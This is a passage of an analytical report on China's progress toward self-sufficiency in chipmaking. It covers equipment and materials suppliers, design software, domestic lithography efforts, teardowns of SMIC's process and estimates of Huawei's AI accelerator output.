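These two product lines explain most of the industry's growth. Naura was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers' revenue grew by an average of 30.5 percent that year, compared with 9.3 percent for the leading foreign ones. But the Chinese companies are cutting prices to take orders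 from one another. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, sees signs that their profit margins are shrinking, which would leave less money for research on machines that are harder to make.

### Cleaning, polishing and ion implantation

Cleaning equipment is one of the easier kinds of tool to localise. The main Chinese suppliers are Naura and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* put China's self-sufficiency in cleaning and photoresist removal at roughly 50 percent. In machines that strip resist with gas, Chinese-owned and Japanese companies tied for the largest share of the world market in 2024, with 35 percent each. Mattson accounted for most of the Chinese share. That market was worth only about $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

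China's domestic supply of polishing machines depends on a single company, Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. China's share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, as the October 2022 controls took effect. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use Hwatsing's machines, so both logic and memory fabs have tested them in production. American Affairs reports that domestic cleaning machines also work well with the repeated patterning steps that SMIC uses to make advanced chips.

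China lost world market share in ion implanters between 2019 and 2024, then gained 2.8 percentage points in 2025, its largest gain in any type of fabrication tool. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group said in 2023 that its implanters covered every implantation step at 28 nm. Naura and Hwatsing have also entered the market. Another maker, Kingstone, had delivered more than 40 machines by mid-2025, according to tokenanalyst's defence-forum post *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, which is weak evidence. Yole Group found that foreign suppliers still dominate the markets for ion implanters, lithography and high-end measurement.

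### Inspection and testing

Inspection machines have to find flaws a few nanometres across on a disc 300 mm wide without holding up production. Skyverse, one of the leading Chinese makers, sells mainly to production lines at 28 nm and above. A fab with poor inspection equipment can still make chips, but it may process a faulty wafer for weeks before anyone notices. The fab also takes longer to find out why its yield is low, which slows improvements to every other Chinese machine on the line.

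Companies test each chip after fabrication to check whether it works. In 2024, Chinese firms, mainly Hangzhou Changchuan and AccoTEST, had 69 percent of the world market for machines that test analog chips and single components such as power transistors, but only 5 percent of the market for machines that test complex processors. AI accelerators need processor testers, and Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne dominate that market.

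In 2025 Chinese companies lost some of their world share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. The losses partly reversed earlier gains in testers and advanced packaging tools, and continued a decline in ordinary assembly equipment. Chinese sales may not have fallen, because demand for AI chips outside China drove up orders for expensive processor testers and packaging machines. Those orders would reduce the Chinese share even if Changchuan sold as many testers as before. The lower share does show that progress in fabrication tools has not spread to the equipment China needs to finish AI chips.

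### YMTC's fabs in Wuhan

The NAND maker YMTC has gone further in adopting Chinese tools than any other large chipmaker.

| Wuhan fab | Chinese share of tools | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | About 20% | Running at 98% of capacity |
| 3 | Just over 50% | Due to start by the end of the year |
| 4 | Target of 60 to 70% | Construction due to begin in 2027 |

The figures for the older fabs come from 임 (2026), in *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*, which also explains why the share rises from one fab to the next. Replacing a machine in a working fab costs money and may lower the yield, whereas engineers can design a new fab around Chinese machines from the start. YMTC's overall share will therefore rise slowly. The first two fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month, and the third should add 50,000 by the end of 2027. If each fab's machines are in proportion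 to its output, the company-wide Chinese share will then be

(200 × 20% + 50 × 50%) ÷ 250 = 26 percent.

The 70 percent figure is also only the top of a planned range. Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026) notes that YMTC had not placed formal orders for the fourth fab when Reuters reported the target. American Affairs had earlier repeated a report that the third fab would use only Chinese equipment. Reuters' sources later said that just over half of its equipment was Chinese, though this included critical machines for stacking the layers of memory cells.

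NAND suits Chinese toolmakers unusually well because chipmakers add storage by stacking more layers, so they can keep using much the same lithography. The hardest task is etching a very narrow, straight hole through the whole stack. AMEC has worked on such etching machines for a decade, and Naura supplies machines for chips with more than 300 layers. A fab for advanced processors could not easily copy YMTC's equipment list, because it needs finer patterns rather than taller stacks. YMTC itself will face more of this difficulty, since it plans to use half of its third fab for DRAM, which relies more on shrinking the circuits.

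YMTC still buys its lithography machines and much of its inspection equipment abroad. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China began mass-producing its own immersion scanners in July 2026. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at only about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

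After the switch, the chips that YMTC made with Chinese equipment at first had more defects and lower yields, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). YMTC still shipped 14 percent of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, reaching third place for the first time, but it made those chips in its older fabs, which use mostly foreign machines. The third fab will be a better test of Chinese tools.

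### Foreign parts inside Chinese machines

Analysts call a machine Chinese if a Chinese company sells it, regardless of where its parts come from. An etching machine needs pumps to empty its chamber, valves to seal it, controllers to meter the gases, a radio-frequency generator to turn the gas into plasma, and sensors to check pressure and temperature. Foreign specialists lead in most of these parts. VAT of Switzerland dominates vacuum valves, Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan make many of the pumps, and MKS of the United States supplies gauges and power generators. Inspection machines depend heavily on foreign lenses, lasers and light detectors.

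If 70 percent of a fab's tools by value are Chinese, and Chinese suppliers make 70 percent of the parts in those tools, only 49 percent of the fab's equipment is Chinese in origin (0.7 × 0.7). Even that figure may overstate the fab's self-sufficiency, since one missing valve can stop a machine whose other parts are all domestic.

Chinese suppliers began with the easier parts, such as metal chambers and gas pipes. Good valves and flow controllers are harder to make because they have to work for years among corrosive gases without leaking or shedding particles. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licences to supply parts for many types of Chinese-made chipmaking equipment. Naura, Piotech and Hwatsing face wider restrictions because they are on the Entity List. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said in August 2023 that domestic suppliers would provide 80 percent of the restricted parts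 for its etching machines by the end of that year and all of them in the second half of 2024. His forecast covered only restricted parts, so AMEC could meet it while still buying many other parts from Japan or Europe.

Claims about how much of a machine is Chinese-made are hard to check. American Affairs notes that the "localization percentage" reported for one domestic scanner depends on the definition and that company documents do not confirm it. A percentage by value, for example, gives little weight to a cheap part, even if only one company makes it.

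Chipmakers and local governments are now trying to build up the parts suppliers as well. In August 2026, 17 semiconductor companies signed equipment, materials and components projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near YMTC's fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). TrendForce reported that at least one supplier in the area already sells in volume to AMEC, Piotech and Naura. Suppliers close to a fab can collect a failed part the same day and find out what went wrong. Foreign parts makers have had this kind of feedback for decades.

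### Wafers, photoresist, gases and targets

A fab has to keep buying materials because it uses them up every day, unlike its machines. Public data on materials are less complete than data on machines, and Chinese companies often announce that they have developed a material long before a fab uses it in quantity. Japan has the strongest overall position in materials. Its companies lead in wafers, photoresist and high-purity metals, partly because they spent many years adjusting their products with the same customers.

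**Silicon wafers.** China makes many of the smaller wafers used for older chips. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across, and Chinese production of these has grown quickly. Eswin, based in Xi'an, is the largest Chinese maker and estimates that it had about 7 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2024. National Silicon Industry Group in Shanghai also makes them. Chinese fabs can use domestic wafers for testing machines and for many mature chips, but the flattest and purest wafers still come mainly from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

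**Photoresist.** This is the weakest of the main materials. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Each resist responds to a particular wavelength of light, and the chemistry gets harder as the wavelength gets shorter:

- Chinese companies make a meaningful share of the resist for 365 nm light, which fabs use for older chips and less demanding layers.
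- Red Avenue and Xuzhou B&C sell resist for 248 nm light, but foreign suppliers have most of the Chinese market.
- Nata and a few others sell small quantities for 193 nm light, the wavelength of the DUV scanners that print China's most advanced chips.
- No Chinese company supplies EUV resist for commercial production.

A Chinese photoresist may work well in a laboratory and still fail to win customers, because a fab has to adjust its exposure and etching steps to each resist and needs every later batch to behave the same way. In January 2019, a bad batch of photoresist from an established supplier ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company cut its quarterly revenue forecast by about $550 million.

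Governments can also use these materials as leverage. Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea in July 2019, during a political dispute. South Korean chipmakers kept producing but had to find other routes and suppliers at short notice. China would have fewer alternatives, because the other capable suppliers are mostly in countries allied with the United States. Photoresist is a priority for the Big Fund's third phase, alongside lithography.

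China does better in **gases and metal targets**. Peric, a state-owned company, is a large producer of gases for cleaning chambers and depositing tungsten. ASML has approved Huate Gas's mixtures for use in its lithography lasers. A target is the block of very pure metal from which a physical vapour deposition machine knocks atoms. Konfoong Materials, based in Ningbo, sells targets to TSMC, although Japan's JX Advanced Metals is the world leader. China's photoresist makers have not won a customer that, like TSMC, had no political reason to choose a Chinese supplier.

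**Photomasks.** Chinese companies make masks for mature chips, and SMIC makes many of its own. Qingyi, an independent mask maker in Shenzhen, says its 28 nm masks are still under development. Mask makers draw the finest patterns with electron-beam mask writers from IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company controlled by Intel, and Japan's NuFlare. American Affairs found no evidence of a comparable Chinese machine proven in production. Masks made in China may therefore depend on imported mask writers.

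### Design software

Design software (EDA) consists of several linked programs. One converts the engineers' description of a processor into logic circuits, and another lays out the transistors and the wires between them. Others check that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the foundry's rules. The foundry supplies a file of these rules for each of its manufacturing processes, and software makers have to adapt their programs to each file.

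Three U.S.-based companies, Cadence, Synopsys and the German-owned Siemens EDA, had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for chip design software in 2024. In August 2022 the United States began to control exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used at about 3 nm and below. Chinese designers could still buy the software they needed for nearly all other chips.

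In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to supply design software to China. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. The restriction affected companies that had broken no rule and could still have their chips made by TSMC under U.S. rules, such as Xiaomi, which had just announced a 3 nm phone processor. The department lifted the requirement on 2 July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to resume approving rare earth exports.

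The ban lasted less than six weeks, too short to show what a permanent one would do. Customers usually license design software for several years and run it on their own computers, so most could continue work they had already started. A longer ban would have hurt them more, as licences expired and they lost access to corrections, technical help and support for new manufacturing processes.

Empyrean, a state-controlled company in Beijing, is the largest Chinese supplier of chip design software. It offers a complete set of programs for display panels and for analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and electrical power. Its circuit simulator can handle 5 nm designs. Primarius, another Chinese company, is known for software that models how transistors behave. Chinese companies are much weaker in the linked programs used to lay out and check large digital processors such as AI accelerators.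 A designer can mix programs from several companies, but the final checks must meet the foundry's requirements, and foundries have spent years matching their processes to the American software.

Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had created design tools for chips at 14 nm and above. Its record is stronger evidence. Huawei lost normal access to American design software after the U.S. put it on the Entity List in 2019, but it still designed phone processors and Ascend accelerators for SMIC's 7 nm process. It has not explained how much it relied on older American programs and how much on new Chinese ones. Huawei also has thousands of experienced chip engineers, so a start-up that lost the same software would probably be much worse off.

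Some announcements in this field deserve suspicion. After rumours of a major breakthrough, a company linked to the toolmaker SiCarrier presented design software at an exhibition in Shenzhen in October 2025, and the audience was disappointed. American Affairs points out that the software was for designing circuit boards, which connect finished chips, and filled no critical gap. SiCarrier later added a program that helps engineers make chips easier to test, and industry observers believe HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, developed it.

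When American software returned in July 2025, most designers lost their strongest reason to switch to Chinese tools. Empyrean's plan to buy Xpeedic, which makes software for designing packages that join several chips, collapsed the same month. Chinese software makers also need experience with new manufacturing processes, which they cannot get by hiring more programmers. Synopsys and Cadence work with TSMC on each new process years before customers use it. Empyrean, which has been on the Entity List since December 2024, has to learn mainly from Chinese foundries, so it can gain little experience with processes that those foundries do not yet have.

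## Can China make advanced chips without foreign lithography machines?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines, but it prints them on immersion DUV scanners from ASML. A Chinese state-owned company began building immersion scanners in 2026, and Chinese fabs are still testing them. China also has a prototype EUV machine that generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip.

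### The smallest feature a machine can print

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the photomask onto the wafer. Light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, so lines that are too close together blur into one. Engineers estimate the smallest printable feature with this formula:

feature size = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. A wider cone carries finer detail. In air the number can't exceed 1, but immersion scanners hold a thin layer of water under the lens, which allows 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the image, such as the mask design, the angle of the light and the photoresist. Engineers work hard to lower it, but for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure it can't fall below 0.25. Typical values give:

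- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm
- EUV: 0.30 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = 12 nm

The EUV machine has the narrower cone of light, but its wavelength is only a fourteenth as long.

These results are the widths of single lines. A gap of similar width has to separate each line from the next, so the pitch, the distance at which the pattern repeats, is about 80 nm with immersion DUV and 25 nm with EUV. The finest wires in a 28 nm chip have a pitch of about 90 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. In SMIC's best process, the finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

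### How DUV machines make 7 nm chips

A fab can achieve a pitch below 80 nm by building one layer out of several coarser patterns, a technique called multiple patterning. The simplest way is to divide the lines between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two passes at a pitch of 80 nm give a pitch of 40 nm, and finer pitches take more passes.

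Alternatively, the fab prints once and uses deposition and etching to multiply the lines. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out how SMIC probably does this for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through its transistors. Their report is the first from a laboratory that the research firm SemiAnalysis set up to take chips apart. The method works like this:

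1. The scanner prints lines with a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy for an immersion machine, and the fab etches them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine coats these lines with a thin film. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
3. The fab removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 64 nm.
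4. The fab uses the walls as the new lines and repeats the coating and etching, which brings the pitch to 32 nm.
5. This produces only long parallel lines, so the scanner has to expose the wafer again to mark where the fab should cut or remove some of them.

A layer that needs three exposures occupies a scanner for three times as long as one that needs a single exposure, so a fab with a fixed number of scanners can process only a third as many wafers through that layer. The fab also pays for additional masks and more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

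Each pass can also ruin chips, and the losses multiply. If each extra step left 99 percent of the chips undamaged, for example, 30 such steps would leave only 74 percent (0.99³⁰). The patterns also have to line up. An error of 3 nm hardly matters when lines are 40 nm wide, but at a pitch of 32.5 nm, where lines are about 16 nm wide, it is almost a fifth of a line's width.

7 nm chips can be made without EUV lithography. After SMIC made one, Dick James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had also made 7 nm products without EUV. He thought multiple patterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, with lower yields and higher costs that the Chinese government might be willing to accept.

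### What teardowns show about SMIC

SMIC has not published a roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them by buying products and cutting open the chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made with a process called N+1.

The better-known discovery came in September 2023, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro (Reuters, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*, 2023). The transistors and wires in the phone's 7 nm processor, the Kirin 9000s, were spaced more finely than SMIC's 14 nm process could print but more coarsely than in 5 nm chips. From this spacing, TechInsights identified the process as SMIC's N+2.

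In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third version of SMIC's process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights found N+3 clearly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, although some observers had expected a 5 nm chip.

STEEL Team and colleagues give enough measurements to estimate the improvement. Chip designers assemble processors from small standard blocks of transistors. The area of a block depends mainly on its height and on the distance between transistor gates, the parts that switch the current. From N+2 to N+3 the height fell from 252 to 228 nm and the gate distance from about 63 to 57 nm, so the area shrank by about 18 percent:

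(57 × 228) ÷ (63 × 252) = 0.82

This puts SMIC's N+3 process level with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that entered volume production in 2020. N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area than the process Intel uses for its newest laptop chips, according to Tom's Hardware, even though SMIC's finest wires are closer together than Intel's, which have a 36 nm pitch.

The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's power-saving cores does 20 percent more work on whole-number calculations while drawing 1 watt. Huawei's circuit design accounts for some of that gap and SMIC's older process for the rest.

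A teardown can't reveal the yield, since Huawei puts only working chips in its phones. 3DTested quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC is using DUV to print such closely spaced wires. According to the same article, SMIC achieved N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. These don't replace ASML's scanners, which print every advanced chip China makes.

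### SMEE

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, was for most of its history the only Chinese company with serious plans to build lithography machines for chip production. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, describes a poor record. SMEE earned about $50 million from a machine that used 248 nm light, then stopped making it because few customers were interested. In 2011, it completed a prototype of the SSA600, a non-immersion 193 nm machine for making 90 nm chips. Customers have used SMEE's machines mainly for chip packaging, a business SMEE moved into a separate company, AMIES, in 2025.

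Sources disagree about how far the SSA600 lithography machine has progressed. AI Futures Project found no commercial sales, but Luke James, who surveyed Chinese toolmakers for Tom's Hardware in August 2026, reports that it was in mass production by May 2025. Even if it was, a 90 nm machine is of little use for making AI chips.

SMEE has also worked on an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, the SSA800. A shareholder announced in December 2023 that SMEE had succeeded, then quickly deleted the post, and no fab is known to have used the machine. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner that uses 248 nm light and can print 110 nm features. James treats this contract as a guide to what SMEE can reliably deliver.

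In November 2026 SMEE exhibited new machines for wafer fabrication and packaging. It said that Chinese suppliers made more than 90 percent of the key components in its fabrication machines and that these were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This would be real progress if the figure covered immersion scanners, but SMEE's sales history suggests that it refers at least partly to simpler machines. The components that Chinese suppliers don't make could also include the lens or laser.

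China's semiconductor industry association said that domestic suppliers accounted for 18 percent of the country's lithography purchases in 2025. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese suppliers had 0.2 percent of world sales. If both figures measured spending on the same machines, China would be buying only about 1 percent of the world's lithography equipment, which is far too low. The association is probably counting machines instead of money, or including cheap machines used for packaging.

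### China's immersion scanners

The first Chinese immersion scanner to reach a major fab came from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022 and linked to Huawei through the toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC was testing it by September 2025. The Financial Times compared its design to the NXT:1950i, an ASML machine from 2008.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, but it has no website and has disclosed nothing about its machines.

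Both reports called this mass production, which is a generous name for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first ones for testing on their production lines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the change more cautiously as a move towards "limited commercial deployment". Chinese lithography at the end of 2026 stood roughly as follows:

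| Type of machine | Prototype | Trials in a fab | Volume production of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's machines without immersion | Yes | Yes | Little known use for advanced or 28 nm chips |
| Immersion DUV (Yuliangsheng and Aishengna) | Yes | Since 2025 | None reported |
| EUV | Since early 2025 | None reported | None |

The Chinese immersion scanner can reportedly print 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multiple patterning. Nobody has published how many wafers it processes in an hour or how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next. ASML's current machine processes 330 wafers an hour with an alignment accuracy of 2.5 nm, according to James. A scanner with much worse alignment could still be useful for 28 nm chips, or for the coarser layers of a 7 nm chip if ASML's machines printed the finest layers.

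The scanner also contains foreign parts. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). If both are right, the lenses must have reached Yuliangsheng indirectly, perhaps from dismantled ASML scanners. A company can get enough lenses that way to build a few machines, but not hundreds. Many other critical components come from Japan, and James attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in supplying them.

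Chinese companies also have under 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A scanner made entirely in China would therefore still need Japanese chemicals to operate.

For two decades, SMEE struggled because fabs didn't want its machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Huawei is now trying to fix this by investing in lithography suppliers, persuading fabs to test their products and running Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own production lines. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan, whom Stanciuc quotes, calls this "a project management role". Huawei's involvement may matter more than the number of machines, because it gets the scanners into working fabs.

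### What an EUV machine needs

ASML's EUV machines contain more than 100,000 components and depend on 5,100 suppliers. China has made the most progress on the light source.

ASML produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into a plasma of around 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. More light means more wafers per hour, so engineers compare sources by their power in watts. The sources in ASML's production machines reach about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method that combines a laser with an electrical discharge.

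Lin Nan, who formerly led work on light sources at ASML, heads another Chinese team. Its source converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. At the lower rate, the laser must deliver about 1.6 times as much energy to produce the same amount of light.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source that produced just over 15 watts and used 90 percent domestic components (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). The company expects commercialising it to take another three to five years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Another South Korean professor,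 Kim Hyung-joon, points out that state-funded projects have to show results and that publicity attracts money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* is also sceptical and warns that state funding can keep money in projects that are politically popular but don't work.

The mirrors are harder to make. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with curved mirrors made of dozens of extremely thin layers. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent remains (0.7¹⁰), which is why the source has to be so powerful. Tiny errors in a mirror's shape also distort the pattern.

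Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and each takes months to make. Zeiss's lithography subsidiary works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. China's main alternative to Zeiss is the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics. In early 2025 the institute brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of improvement.

An EUV mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern in a light-absorbing layer on top. Japan's Hoya and AGC dominate production of the unpatterned plates, which must be almost free of defects, and China still lacks a proven machine for writing the pattern onto them. Finally, China needs a photoresist that reacts to EUV light. Chinese companies have barely begun research on one, according to AI Futures Project. China could import masks and photoresist at first, as it does for DUV, but a fab that used them would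 still depend on Japan.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype earlier that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering their old employer's machines. Some worked under false names, with matching identity cards. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

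The Chinese prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. Engineers made the prototype much larger to increase its power. They took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while cameras record every step.

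These details come from anonymous sources, though Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). The prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to James, and there are no later reports that it has.

### When could Chinese EUV machines make chips?

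Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
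| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |
| The bank UBS, September 2026 | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before about 2036 |

The estimates of 2030 and 2037 can both be right. ASML shipped demonstration EUV machines from 2006 to 2008, and TSMC first used EUV for commercial 5 nm chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. AI Futures Project judges the Shenzhen prototype to be at about the stage of those demonstration machines, so the same interval counted from 2025 would end between 2037 and 2039. AI Futures Project also compares the two efforts from their start. The Western industry needed 23 years from its first commercial EUV programme in 1997, so at the same pace China would finish in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021.

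This method relies on a single example, because only ASML has ever succeeded. The estimate also depends on which ASML machine the comparison starts from. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that prototype, the same calculation gives 2044 for commercial 5 nm production instead of the late 2030s.

China might develop an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine faster than ASML did. It knows that tin droplets work as a source of EUV light, so it can skip the years ASML spent on xenon. It can recruit ASML's former employees, steal trade secrets and keep paying for a machine that has no commercial prospects yet. AI may help with software and simulation. But ASML had the optics maker Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf and demanding customers such as TSMC, while China's suppliers and fabs have much less experience. A few working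 chips around 2030 seem plausible. Commercial production before 2035 would require China to complete the later stages of development much faster than ASML did, and those stages depend on making the machine reliable, which China cannot do just by copying a design.

Forecasts for immersion DUV are earlier. UBS expects China to mass-produce these machines within two to five years (TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese scanners between 2032 and 2038. That forecast predates the July reports about Aishengna, but five machines on trial would not change it much. The UBS analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies compares China's position to ASML's in 2004 (Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). ASML shipped its first immersion scanner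 that year, 14 years before TSMC began producing 7 nm chips.

### Could the chips catch up first?

Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that SMIC can make better chips without waiting for a Chinese scanner. It can run more wafers through the ASML machines it owns, print finer patterns with more exposures and improve its circuit layouts. Huawei is also developing LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits so that a chip can hold more transistors without smaller features.

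The teardowns support part of this argument. SMIC went from N+1 to N+3 in about three years without EUV, and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Whether SMIC can make AI chips this way is a separate question from how many it can make.

But SMIC has not closed the gap with TSMC in manufacturing processes. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, and SMIC's first 7 nm chips appeared about four years later. SMIC's N+3 process appeared in 2025, about five years after TSMC's comparable N6. By 2026 TSMC was producing 2 nm chips. SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips, but AI Futures Project says the yields are still too low to be viable.

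Multiple patterning also increases the number of scanners SMIC needs. China can still import one ASML model that can print 7 nm chips, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch licences. The MATCH Act, which is before Congress, would end those sales. SMIC would then have to expand with the ASML machines already in China and whatever Aishengna could deliver. Aishengna's planned output for 2027 is about 15 percent of the number of immersion scanners ASML supplies in a typical year.

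## How many AI chips can China make, and how good are they?

Huawei, China's largest supplier of AI accelerators, will probably finish about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the accelerators that Nvidia makes that year. SMIC could probably make enough processors for Huawei to produce more, but China is short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them.

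### From wafers to processors

A die is the rectangle of silicon that a company cuts from a finished wafer. The number of accelerators a foundry can support depends on four quantities:

accelerators per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Multiplying the result by the speed of one accelerator gives the total computing power. Analysts often express this total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would match it on paper.

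SMIC does not publish how many advanced wafers it processes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The analysts called this estimate conservative. Phone processors and other companies' chips take up much of that capacity, and the analysts thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month for its Ascend AI chips.

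Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer 300 mm across has room for 177 such dies by area alone, but rectangles waste space along a round edge. A common approximation, in which A is the area of one die in mm², subtracts that waste:

dies per wafer = (π × 300² ÷ 4A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

For 400 mm² the answer is about 143.

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects land at random, a die with twice the area has the smaller die's yield squared. The research group Epoch AI (2026) illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of these processors worked, a larger die from the same production line, with an area of A mm², would have a yield of 0.70 raised to the power of A ÷ 137.

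| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, also uses two dies, so on these assumptions a wafer yields seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. A 910C has nearly 80% of an H100's computing power and a 950 has about 50%. A wafer of 950s therefore provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, which would explain why Huawei made the 950, its 2026 chip, slower than the 910C.

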